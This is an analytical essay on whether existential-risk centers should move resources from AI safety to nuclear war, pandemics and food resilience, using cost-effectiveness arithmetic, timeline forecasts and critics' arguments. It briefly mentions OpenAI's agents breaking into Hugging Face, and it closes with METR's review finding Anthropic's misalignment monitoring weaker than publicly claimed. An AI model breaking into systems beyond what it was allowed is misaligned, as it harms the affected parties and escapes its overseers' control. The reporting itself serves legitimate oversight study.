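Nuclear war is a fairly easy opponent for AI in this calculation. The same method can be used for engineered pandemics and food resilience. Let p be the chance that the AI transition ends in an existential catastrophe, h the yearly chance of one from the other risk, and T the number of years until the transition. Then:

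> AI's advantage = p ÷ (h × T)

Setting this equal to the break-even factor, F, gives the longest wait at which AI still comes out ahead:

> T = p ÷ (h × F)

The table uses Ord's risk estimates and the 2026 break-even factors for philanthropy, with the same assumptions as before.

| Alternative to AI | Break-even factor | Longest wait if AI risk is 1% | If 5% | If 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 60 | 17 years | 83 years | 167 years |
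| Engineered pandemics | 36 | 10 months | 4 years | 8 years |
| Food resilience | 1,100 | 10 months | 4 years | 8 years |

Unless the risk from AI is low, the date of the AI transition hardly matters to the choice between AI and nuclear war, but it matters a great deal when comparing AI with pandemics or food. Someone who accepts Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from AI should give the next dollar to AI if the transition will come before about 2035, and to pandemics or food if it will come later.

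The pandemic figures are the least certain. Using 80,000 Hours' much lower estimate of biological risk would put AI ahead on almost any timeline. Spreading Ord's one in 30 evenly over the century may also overstate the danger in the next few years, since McAleese expects synthetic biology to become more dangerous as it advances. But AI could speed up that advance.

### Two forecasts from November 2026

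The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, now predicts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone for research than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

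Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup. Less than three months earlier, even Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Several simple extrapolations then gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These methods share much of the same evidence, a good deal of it from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

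Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has longer timelines, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could speed up AI research enormously without more computing power. Kokotajlo thinks it probably could, and Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident.

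Erdil's median is 14 years away, well past the eight-year limit for pandemics and food. But the median is the wrong number to use. AI's advantage is proportional to 1 ÷ T, so a small chance of a very early transition can count for more than a large chance of a late one. To get a rough idea, give Erdil's forecast a 20% chance of a transition in two years, 30% in eight years and 50% in 30 years. Only the 20% and the median come from Erdil, and the rest is filled in to match them. Averaging 1 ÷ T gives:

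> 0.2 ÷ 2 + 0.3 ÷ 8 + 0.5 ÷ 30 = 0.154

This is the same as for a transition certain to come in six and a half years. For the AI Futures Project, a 50% chance of a transition in one year and a 50% chance in five years gives 0.6, the same as for a transition certain to come in 20 months.

AI beats pandemics and food on both forecasts if the risk from AI is 10%, and loses on both if the risk is 1%. The choice of forecast changes the result only in between, such as at 5%, where AI wins on the AI Futures Project's dates but loses on Erdil's. People deciding whether to stay with AI often argue about timelines, but their estimates of how dangerous the transition would be can matter just as much.

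The date of the transition matters more because spending on AI safety probably won't stay level. If the transition comes in 2027, most of the new philanthropic money from AI fortunes will arrive too late, and people already in the field will do nearly all the work that can affect it. If it comes in 2040, the field may gain many billions of dollars and thousands more researchers first, so a researcher who joins today would contribute a much smaller share of the total effort. AI safety is therefore more neglected if the transition is near, measured by the total effort that comes before it.

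### Work that arrives too late

A short deadline also limits what a center can usefully do. Research takes years to plan, fund and publish, and training takes even longer to have an effect. CSER's master's students need a year to finish the degree and probably several more to reach jobs with much influence. If AI transforms the world in 2027, a three-year research project on how to govern it will come too late to help, however important the subject is.

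In *Broad Timelines*, an early 2026 essay from Forethought, Toby Ord forecasts when AI will be able to take over the world if it has the wrong goals, and will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He puts the chance of this happening within five years at about one in five. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, so it would keep about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. Ord once thought there was no time to write another book after *The Precipice*, and now thinks that was a mistake.

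Slow projects can also grow. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want their advice. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

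That is reasonable if Ord's dates are right, but much less so if the AI Futures Project's are. Ord also accepts that AI safety and governance work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favors quick projects. In some cases he thinks this matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

Centers that use short timelines to justify slow work on AI face a further difficulty. If the transition would also settle the other risks, for better or worse, then a three-year project on any subject is useful only if the transition is more than three years away, so it makes sense to compare slow projects on that assumption. Removing the two-year possibility from the version of Erdil's forecast above, and scaling up the other probabilities, is equivalent to assuming that the transition will definitely happen in about 15 years. Pandemics and food then rank above AI even if the risk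 from AI is 10%. With the AI Futures Project's dates, the remaining possibility is a transition in five years, and AI stays ahead at a 10% risk but not at 5%.

Short timelines are a strong reason to do AI work that pays off within months, such as advising legislators on a bill or examining a company's safety plan, but a poor reason for a center to start a degree program about AI. Ben Todd reported in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* that people might be neglecting measures that would help if transformative AI were less than three years away, though he added that this might be because most people can't do much in that situation. A center should probably ask whether it has ever changed an important decision at short notice before assuming it can do so now.

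### Closing a group is easier than starting one

AI timeline forecasts can change faster than organizations can. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace almost all remote workers was 2027 a few years ago, and he later moved it back somewhat. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November update moved the group's forecasts earlier again.

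The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast even more sharply. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. All of these people may be right to follow the evidence, but a center that rewrote its program every time forecasts changed would never finish a three-year project.

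Some of these changes would also be hard to undo, which is why Jehn wanted funders to keep groups outside AI running. CSER took three years to hire its first postdoctoral researchers, and AI governance took about a decade to become a substantial field. If a group closes, its staff find other jobs, and the next generation of students has nobody to learn from.

A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a funder closes the only group that studies some risk, to save five years of its budget, and that rebuilding the group would take another five years. If transformative AI arrives within the first five years and settles the matter, the world loses at most five years of work. If it doesn't, the world loses ten. With Ord's one-in-five chance of an arrival within five years, the expected loss is:

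> 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 years of work

Each year of savings means 1.8 years of lost work. For someone who is 90% sure that the transition will come within five years, the expected loss is only 5.5 years, and the need to rebuild barely affects the decision.

This is a much stronger reason to protect small fields than large ones. AI safety would survive without the broad-mandate centers, but research on food for a world without sunlight might not survive the loss of a single organization. That fragility is a reason to keep an organization only if its work is valuable enough to justify its budget.

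### Whose portfolio?

Ord generally advises planning for the whole range of plausible dates. He thinks governments should do more to prepare for an early transition, when the world would be least ready, but he suspects that people who already work on AI safety undervalue projects that take five years or more. If the transition comes in 2035, the leading companies and the government in Washington may be different, and the public may be much angrier about AI, so some plans that look hopeless today could succeed.

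Forethought's essay is about the mix of fast and slow work on AI, and a center could follow its advice completely while working only on AI. Extending the argument to other risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics, requires the additional point that if the transition is late, state risks have longer to accumulate and work on them does more good. This gives even donors who expect transformative AI soon a further reason to keep some money and people on other risks.

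Broad timelines also create a reputational risk. Ord worries that if many years pass without a transformation, the public will dismiss people who talked about AI risk. A center with good work on other risks might keep more of its credibility than one whose work had all assumed a transformation in 2027.

The ideal portfolio is for the community as a whole, so it doesn't determine what a particular center should do. Even if funders and researchers together should put 80% of their effort into AI and 20% into other risks, each center need not divide its staff the same way. Splitting CSER's team of fourteen in that ratio would leave about three people for all the other risks combined, and they might achieve less than a whole team working on one subject. Five centers of equal size could give the community the same overall balance if four worked only on AI and the fifth worked only on other risks.

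A center should base its choices on the difference between the portfolio the community has and the one it ought to have. Because philanthropists give so much more to AI safety than to nuclear risk, a center could be very confident that AI matters most and still conclude that the next team should work on something else. It could also conclude that the community has too few people who can respond quickly to events in AI, and try to supply them.

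Specializing like this works only if someone keeps track of which risks the centers cover between them. If every center assumes that another will work on the neglected risks, none will. And if they all switch to AI because of the same forecast, the other risks will go uncovered, even though each center made a defensible choice. There are few enough broad-mandate centers that their directors could tell one another what they plan to drop.

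## Critics who think AI risk was overrated from the start

The calculations so far have used estimates from people who take AI risk seriously, such as Toby Ord's one in ten. Even premise 3, which favors the other risks, assumes that AI matters more and concerns only whether the other risks are neglected enough to make up the difference. Many critics don't accept that AI matters more, but their reasons vary widely, and some wouldn't justify a center's moving from AI to nuclear war.

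### Doubts about the danger itself

Some critics don't believe that AI is likely to destroy humanity. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru considers such claims overblown. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that the heads of AI companies market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the danger a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

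These critics dispute the importance of AI risk. If they are right, the case for turning back doesn't depend on premises 1 and 2, because a problem that barely exists doesn't deserve more work, however few people study it.

The argument about superintelligence can't have begun as marketing for OpenAI or Anthropic, because FHI was making it years before either company existed, though executives do have reasons to exaggerate how powerful their products are. Unreliability also doesn't make a system safe. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was more than hype, though it was nowhere near an existential catastrophe.

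AI experts are divided too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), respondents named what they considered the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One complained that people rule out catastrophe as impossible, while another wrote that the current approach doesn't lead to general AI at all.

A center can take the critics into account without deciding whether they are right. Suppose there is a probability c that AI poses no existential risk, and otherwise Ord's 10% is correct. The risk to use is then:

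> expected AI risk = 10% × (1 − c)

If transformative AI is five years away, returns to spending are logarithmic and only philanthropic money counts, the next dollar does more good reducing AI risk than nuclear risk until the expected risk from AI falls below 0.3%. Someone would have to be 97% sure that the critics are right before switching to nuclear risk. Work on engineered pandemics becomes a better use of the dollar than AI once the expected risk from AI falls below 6%, so a 40% chance that the critics are right would be enough to justify that switch. People who doubt that AI is very capable usually expect the transition later, if at all, which lowers both thresholds.

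### The "doomer industrial complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, thinks fear of AI is manufactured. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by rich effective altruists. The evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. In September 2026, Sacks told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear was becoming "a panic".

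The poll is weak evidence for a funded campaign. China and the United States differ in many ways that could affect opinion of AI, including their news media and what people expect it to do to their jobs. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the fears the billionaires talk about, which suggests that donors did not shape public opinion. That reply is less convincing now that *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But Forlini also notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began attacking effective altruism, so donors aren't the only people who could have spread the idea.

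Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has spent years mapping organizations concerned with existential risk from AI. In November 2025 the map showed hundreds of groups and more than $1 billion in funding from a small circle of donors. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the movement was top-down rather than grassroots. A new version in October 2026 showed about $2.9 billion in funding.

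That figure combines past grants, transfers and projected giving. Its size is plausible, since AI safety philanthropy for 2025 and 2026 alone should come to about $2.35 billion. But it doesn't measure what the field has spent, because some of the money hasn't arrived, and adding transfers to grants can count the same dollar twice. If a donor gives $100 million to a fund that passes on $80 million to researchers, the two payments add up to $180 million, though only $100 million entered the field.

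The $2.9 billion is also not a yearly figure. Dividing it by the roughly $30 million that philanthropists give each year for nuclear risk would suggest that AI gets 97 times as much, but comparing a single year's giving for each cause puts the ratio at 60.

A still larger total depends heavily on the definition used. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the New York Post on a Bull Moose Project report, according to which a network around Coefficient Giving has already spent $5.9 billion. The report counts only $611 million in gifts to political candidates, "dark money groups" and AI safety organizations. The other nine-tenths presumably went elsewhere, and Coefficient Giving supports many causes unrelated to AI. The blog post calls the newspaper's presentation deceptive.

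A map of funding for AI existential-risk work also leaves out the money on the other side. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others to discourage AI regulation. By October 2026 it had gone a quarter without new donations, and political funds favoring AI safety had become a major force. So Sacks is right that the AI safety movement has money and influence, but Anthropic's public offering alone raised 28 times Weiss-Blatt's total.

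Weiss-Blatt's research is good evidence that AI risk is no longer neglected (premise 2) and that a few donors built much of the field, but not that the danger is small. As Adelstein put it, wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". I find a more modest version of the charge harder to dismiss. If one donor supports ten organizations partly because they share its view of AI, their agreement should count for less than that of ten organizations that reached the view separately.

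### Whether existential risk crowds out present harms

Researchers in AI ethics have a different complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes critics in the Washington Post who accused believers in AI risk of obsessing "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". In The Seattle Focal's *AI Hype Distracts from Real Harms as Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender likewise warns that hype steers regulators toward hypothetical risks while workers, communities and public services face real ones.

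This objection can hold even if AI poses some risk. It adds a downside that the marginal-value formula leaves out and another possible use for the money.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) breaks the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

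They find no evidence for the first effect. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Many academics and members of civil society signed the same 2023 statement on extinction risk as the executives did. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer, but the demand for evidence of cause and effect is fair.

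In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how headlines affect individuals' concerns about AI, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. They worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms.

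That counts against the simplest version of the distraction claim, but a reader can worry about two things at once, whereas a grant or a legislator's afternoon usually goes to only one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. At least some officials are still acting on present harms. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, while company heads were warning loudly about superintelligence.

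Experts' worries don't divide neatly into present and future either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of AI risk worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer. The next most common were concentrated power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each).

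The objection gives a broad-mandate center a reason to focus less on AI extinction scenarios, but no reason to focus more on pandemics or nuclear war. Someone who accepts it might prefer that the center's money go to research on biased hiring software, which is outside the center's remit. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can make other existential risks worse through its effects on society and politics, which would bring some present harms within the remit. For example, a center could study whether AI-generated disinformation would make a nuclear crisis harder to control. But the paper proposes mechanisms and leaves estimates of their likelihood to later work, so it doesn't show how much of a center's time they deserve.

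### Thorstad's algebra

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that existential risk is very high, and argues that this makes reducing it less valuable than people suppose. Thorstad disputes the belief, common among effective altruists, that preventing extinction is astronomically important because the future could be so long.

The basic model gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets a century's value only if it survives that century, so the expected value of the future is:

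> v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + ... = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and doesn't change later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by f·r. Survival is worth v/r, which is this century's v plus the expected value of all the later ones. Multiplying the two gives:

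> value of the project = f·r × v/r = f·v

The project's value doesn't depend on the level of risk. If r is 20%, cutting it by 10% raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. Survival is worth 5v, so the project is worth 0.1v. If r is 2%, a 10% cut adds only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50v, so the project is still worth 0.1v. Even a project that eliminated all of this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century.

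It is probably harder to cut a risk from 20% to 10% than from 2% to 1%, so Thorstad also considers cuts of a fixed number of percentage points. On this measure, pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk even more. A cut of one point is worth 0.5v if the risk is 2% but only 0.05v if it is 20%, because when risk is high, people saved from this century's danger will probably face another soon. The case is somewhat stronger if later centuries are worth more. If value grows steadily, with the hundredth century worth a hundred times as much as the first, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20% and 5v at 2%.

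Thorstad's argument favors causes outside the centers' remit, such as poverty, but it does not favor neglected risks over AI. A small cut of d in total risk is worth d·v/r whether it comes from AI or from nuclear war. With Ord's figures, removing 1% of the AI risk lowers total risk by 0.1 percentage points, and removing 1% of the nuclear risk lowers it by 0.001 points, so the first is worth 100 times as much for any value of v/r. The argument therefore reduces importance by the same factor on both sides of the break-even calculation and leaves the ratio unchanged.

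However, Thorstad's argument indirectly weakens the case for prioritizing AI, because if the distant future counts for less, deaths among people alive now make up more of what is at stake. If only those deaths are counted, AI is at most 10 times as important as nuclear war, rather than 100 times, and 10 is well below the philanthropic break-even factor of 60. The argument also makes disasters from which humanity would recover relatively more important, and nuclear war and pandemics are much more likely to cause such disasters than to cause extinction.

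### Could AI end the dangerous period?

The best reply to Thorstad is that risk won't stay high. If humanity is passing through a short "time of perils" and will then be fairly safe, surviving this century gives access to a very long future. With N dangerous centuries, a project that cuts risk in the first one is worth:

> f·v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × value of a safe future

The second term contains nearly all the potential value. It shrinks quickly as N grows, because humanity must also survive all the other dangerous centuries. The table gives the value of a 10% cut when the risk in each dangerous century is 20%. The one-century column applies the formula to a case that Thorstad's own table omits.

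| Risk per century afterward | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 3v |

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a drop unconvincing. Humanity might become wiser, but even a single world government would have at most about twenty times as many people to care about, which would change priorities far less than the argument requires. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but the model behind that hope treats consumption as the source of risk, while most pessimists blame new technology. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but much less against engineered diseases or hostile AI.

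Nick Bostrom has suggested that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage every risk. Thorstad mentions this only in a footnote, setting it aside as too complicated to settle in one paper. That is a large gap, since people who focus on AI often believe AI could do this. If superintelligence arrives this century and reduces later risk to 0.1% per century, the 10% cut is worth 20v, or 200 times its value in the basic model.

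But the reply works only if AI keeps risk low for a very long time. If AI reduces risk to 1%, the same cut is worth only 2v. A single entity with that much power could also be a catastrophe itself. Anyone who agrees with Gebru that companies oversell their systems has little reason to expect those systems to make the world safe.

The reply also raises the value of preventing nuclear war or a pandemic before the transition, because either could stop humanity from reaching the safer period. It supports prioritizing AI over those risks only if AI's danger is concentrated in the next few years.

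### Who sets the agenda

Other critics object to how the field decides what is important. The best-known critique of this kind, *Democratising Risk* (2021), came from researchers at two of the centers, Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER. They argued that the study of existential risk was dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", which combined faith in technological progress, a utilitarian concern for the number of future lives, and the belief that the far future matters most. Cremer and Kemp thought that few people share these views, yet the field was using them to make judgments on behalf of everyone. They wanted a wider range of methods and participants, more attention to what makes societies vulnerable, and democratic control over responses to the risks.

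Cremer and Kemp also wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly for fear of losing funding. Their argument gives a reason to trust estimates of AI risk less, though it doesn't show that the estimates are too high. Scholars who would have produced different estimates may have kept quiet or never received a grant.

Funding has since grown a lot but is still concentrated. Coefficient Giving supplied almost three-quarters of AI safety philanthropy in 2025 and expects to supply more than half in 2026. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that it made 226 grants in 2025 and has a staff of 70. If those 70 people share a mistaken view of AI, no other donor is large enough to correct for it.

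When Sacks made a cruder version of this charge, a spokesperson for the organization replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Adelstein called the field "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics say, with hundreds of groups that don't necessarily coordinate. *A genealogy of AI safety* adds that government funding exceeded philanthropic funding around 2023, that 24 new organizations started in 2024, and that investors have put about $268 million into safety startups. Governments probably no longer provide more than philanthropists, given the small budgets of the British and American institutes. The number of organizations is also a poor safeguard if most of them apply to the same donor.

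Some of the money comes from the industry that the field is supposed to scrutinize. Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit that funds work on catastrophic AI misuse, has invested in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds, according to the EA Forum's page on it. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the leading companies is coming to depend on their market value. For example, Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's agents, is funded by Coefficient Giving, whose future budget will depend partly on AI fortunes.

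This could bias the work in either direction. A donor who owns AI shares gains if people believe that AI will be enormously powerful and loses if governments stop companies from building it. So far the money hasn't kept prominent researchers from criticizing the companies. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of using "safety branding" to court investors and the public while racing to build self-improving AI. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed it, and the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the center's support for the statement. But famous people with established organizations can risk offending a donor, and if a junior researcher dropped a critical project to avoid doing so, there would be no public record of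 it.

Dependence on AI wealth also exposes the field to a crash. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter would have guessed more than 10%. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed as well. Another commenter suggested that this may not matter much, because AI safety money would be worth less if AI had stalled.

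That is some comfort for AI safety, but it doesn't help a center's other programs. A fall in AI stocks wouldn't make nuclear war or a pandemic less likely, so a center that uses AI money to pay for work on other risks could lose it just when those risks had become a larger share of the danger. Tallinn's fund, for example, was for years the main supporter of ALLFED's research on food.

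## Comparative advantage and what small, broad centers do best

Even if the next dollar should go to reducing the risk of nuclear war or pandemics, a particular center may be the wrong place to spend it. Premise 4 is that broad-mandate centers are well placed to work on those risks. Whether that is true depends on what else their staff could do with the time.

In economics, an organization has an absolute advantage at a task if it gets more done per person than others do. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less other valuable work to do the task than others would. An organization that is worse than another at everything will usually still have a comparative advantage at something, because it has less to give up.

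Neither is the same as neglectedness, which describes a problem, not the people who might work on it. Very few researchers study how to feed people after a huge volcanic eruption, but a center full of AI policy experts might be bad at that research.

### A lab and a center

Suppose an AI lab and a center can each do AI safety work and cross-risk work, meaning research on several catastrophic risks together or on how one affects another.

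| | AI work per staff-year | Cross-risk work per staff-year | Cross-risk work given up per unit of AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 10 units | 4 units | 0.4 |
| Center | 2 units | 2 units | 1 |

The lab has an absolute advantage in both AI and cross-risk work, but the center has a comparative advantage in cross-risk work. To produce 4 units of cross-risk work, the lab needs one staff-year and gives up 10 units of AI work. The center needs two staff-years but gives up only 4 units of AI work, so 6 more units of AI work get done if the center does the cross-risk work.

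Centers should leave AI to the labs if somebody has to do the cross-risk work, but AI may matter so much that nobody should. Let w be the value of one unit of AI work, measured in units of cross-risk work. A staff-year at the lab is worth 10w on AI and 4 on cross-risk work, so the lab should work on AI when w is more than 0.4. A staff-year at the center is worth 2w on AI and 2 on cross-risk work, so the center should work on AI only when w is more than 1.

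| Value of w | Lab: AI or cross-risk | Center: AI or cross-risk | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 or 4 | 0.6 or 2 | both do cross-risk work |
| 0.7 | 7 or 4 | 1.4 or 2 | lab does AI, center does cross-risk work |
| 3 | 30 or 4 | 6 or 2 | both do AI |

The two organizations should specialize only if w, the value of a unit of AI work relative to a unit of other work, is between 0.4 and 1. If w is 3, the center should work on AI even though a lab employee does five times as much AI work. Whether the center should work on AI therefore depends on how important AI is and how much another unit of AI work adds to what others are doing, as well as on comparative advantage.

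The textbook version of comparative advantage also assumes that the two sides can trade. No lab will send its engineers to study nuclear winter in exchange for a center studying deceptive AI, so a center has to take the labs' behavior as given and compare how much its own work would add on each problem.

A center can multiply those numbers by the earlier break-even estimates. On Toby Ord's figures, with logarithmic returns and counting only philanthropy, a typical organization's next dollar does about 1.7 times as much good on AI as on nuclear war (100 ÷ 60). A center that is twice as good at nuclear work as at AI work, compared with the typical organization in each field, should therefore choose nuclear work. The next dollar does only a twelfth as much good on AI as on engineered pandemics (3 ÷ 36), so a center should stay with AI only if it is more than 12 times as good at AI work as at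 pandemic work, by the same comparison.

Short timelines change both results. If the AI transition is five years away, AI's lead over nuclear war rises from 1.7 to 33, which only a center far better at nuclear work than at AI work could overcome. AI's lead over pandemics would be 1.7, so an ordinary difference in skill could still determine which of the two a center should work on.

### What the centers lack

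Nobody has measured these skills, but there is good evidence about university centers' resources. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains why so much AI safety research has left universities. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. The average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, compares to three years in any other field.

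Limited access to models is a less clear-cut handicap. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to study the best models. But some company employees report having little more access than academics.

Universities can also be slow with ordinary administration. Sandberg recalls a joke unit of work at FHI called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. GCRI and the Future of Life Institute are outside universities, so they avoid this problem but also lack a university's standing.

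A shortage of chips seriously hinders research on how AI models work but barely affects research on how a nuclear crisis escalates, so it gives the centers a comparative disadvantage in technical AI research. Neither the shortage nor low pay gives them one in AI policy, because chips matter much less there and low pay is a problem in every subject.

### What they have

Academics are freer to publish than company researchers are. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, so people avoided projects they didn't expect to be approved. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Academic centers can also do work that an AI company would be unlikely to pay for. For example, Physics Today reports that a CSER researcher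 developed a bond-index project to help big investors see where their money goes and keep it out of AI if they wish.

The centers are less independent of donors than of companies. The Future of Life Institute helps fund XLab, and effective altruist donors have supported several of the others. A researcher with a university post doesn't answer to a company's communications team, but can still lose funding if a donor loses interest in the subject.

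Academic standing may make the centers more credible. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest, and suggests that the AI safety field gave up some of this trust when it built its own institutions. But people who trust scientists in general may not trust a professor of existential risk. Krueger also says that most academics considered AI alignment "very fringe" until quite recently.

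Having several disciplines in one center is probably more valuable. CSER and XLab employ or work with physicists, epidemiologists, computer scientists, political scientists and economists. Sandberg lists a mixed team among the things that served FHI best, though Oxford made it nearly impossible to hire senior people from disciplines other than philosophy. FHI also found many job applicants too narrowly focused, and in 2018 it started a two-year program for young researchers partly to remedy this.

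FHI's breadth helped when the pandemic came. In early 2020 its biosafety team warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. Its researchers then set up a forecasting project that advised officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. An institute that had put everyone on AI after *Superintelligence* could not have responded so quickly.

Staff at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) also exert influence less publicly. Some have worked inside government agencies on arms control and online regulation. Others have joined role-playing exercises with military leaders to show them how easily they could make decisions that raise the risk of conflict. CSER's director, S. M. Amadae, said it was "eye-opening" how easily the players were persuaded to buy more types of weapons. CSER also reports that workshops it helped organize at the Vatican fed into the Pope's encyclical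 on climate change. These are the center's own accounts, and while they show that powerful people listened, they aren't evidence that any risk fell.

Teaching is the easiest way for a small center to have an effect out of proportion to the size of its staff. CSER's first master's students, whose backgrounds include medicine, mathematics and politics, finished in July 2026 and are moving into finance, the civil service and think tanks. A PhD program will follow in fall 2027. Holz hopes that XLab will eventually offer a degree too, and wants "to create a new discipline that holistically addresses existential threats".

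Students who want to work only on AI can now train in many other places. GovAI's three-month fellowship had 74 people in 2025, more than twice as many as CSER's first class. Applications to ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Far fewer programs teach nuclear risk, pandemics and AI together, so the centers have a stronger case for general courses than for another AI safety fellowship. However, CSER's graduates have not been working long enough to show whether employers need many generalists.

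### METR's review of Anthropic

The best recent evidence that a small outside organization can contribute on AI comes from METR, the nonprofit evaluator that estimated how much Anthropic's research has sped up. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

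Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also concluded, from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

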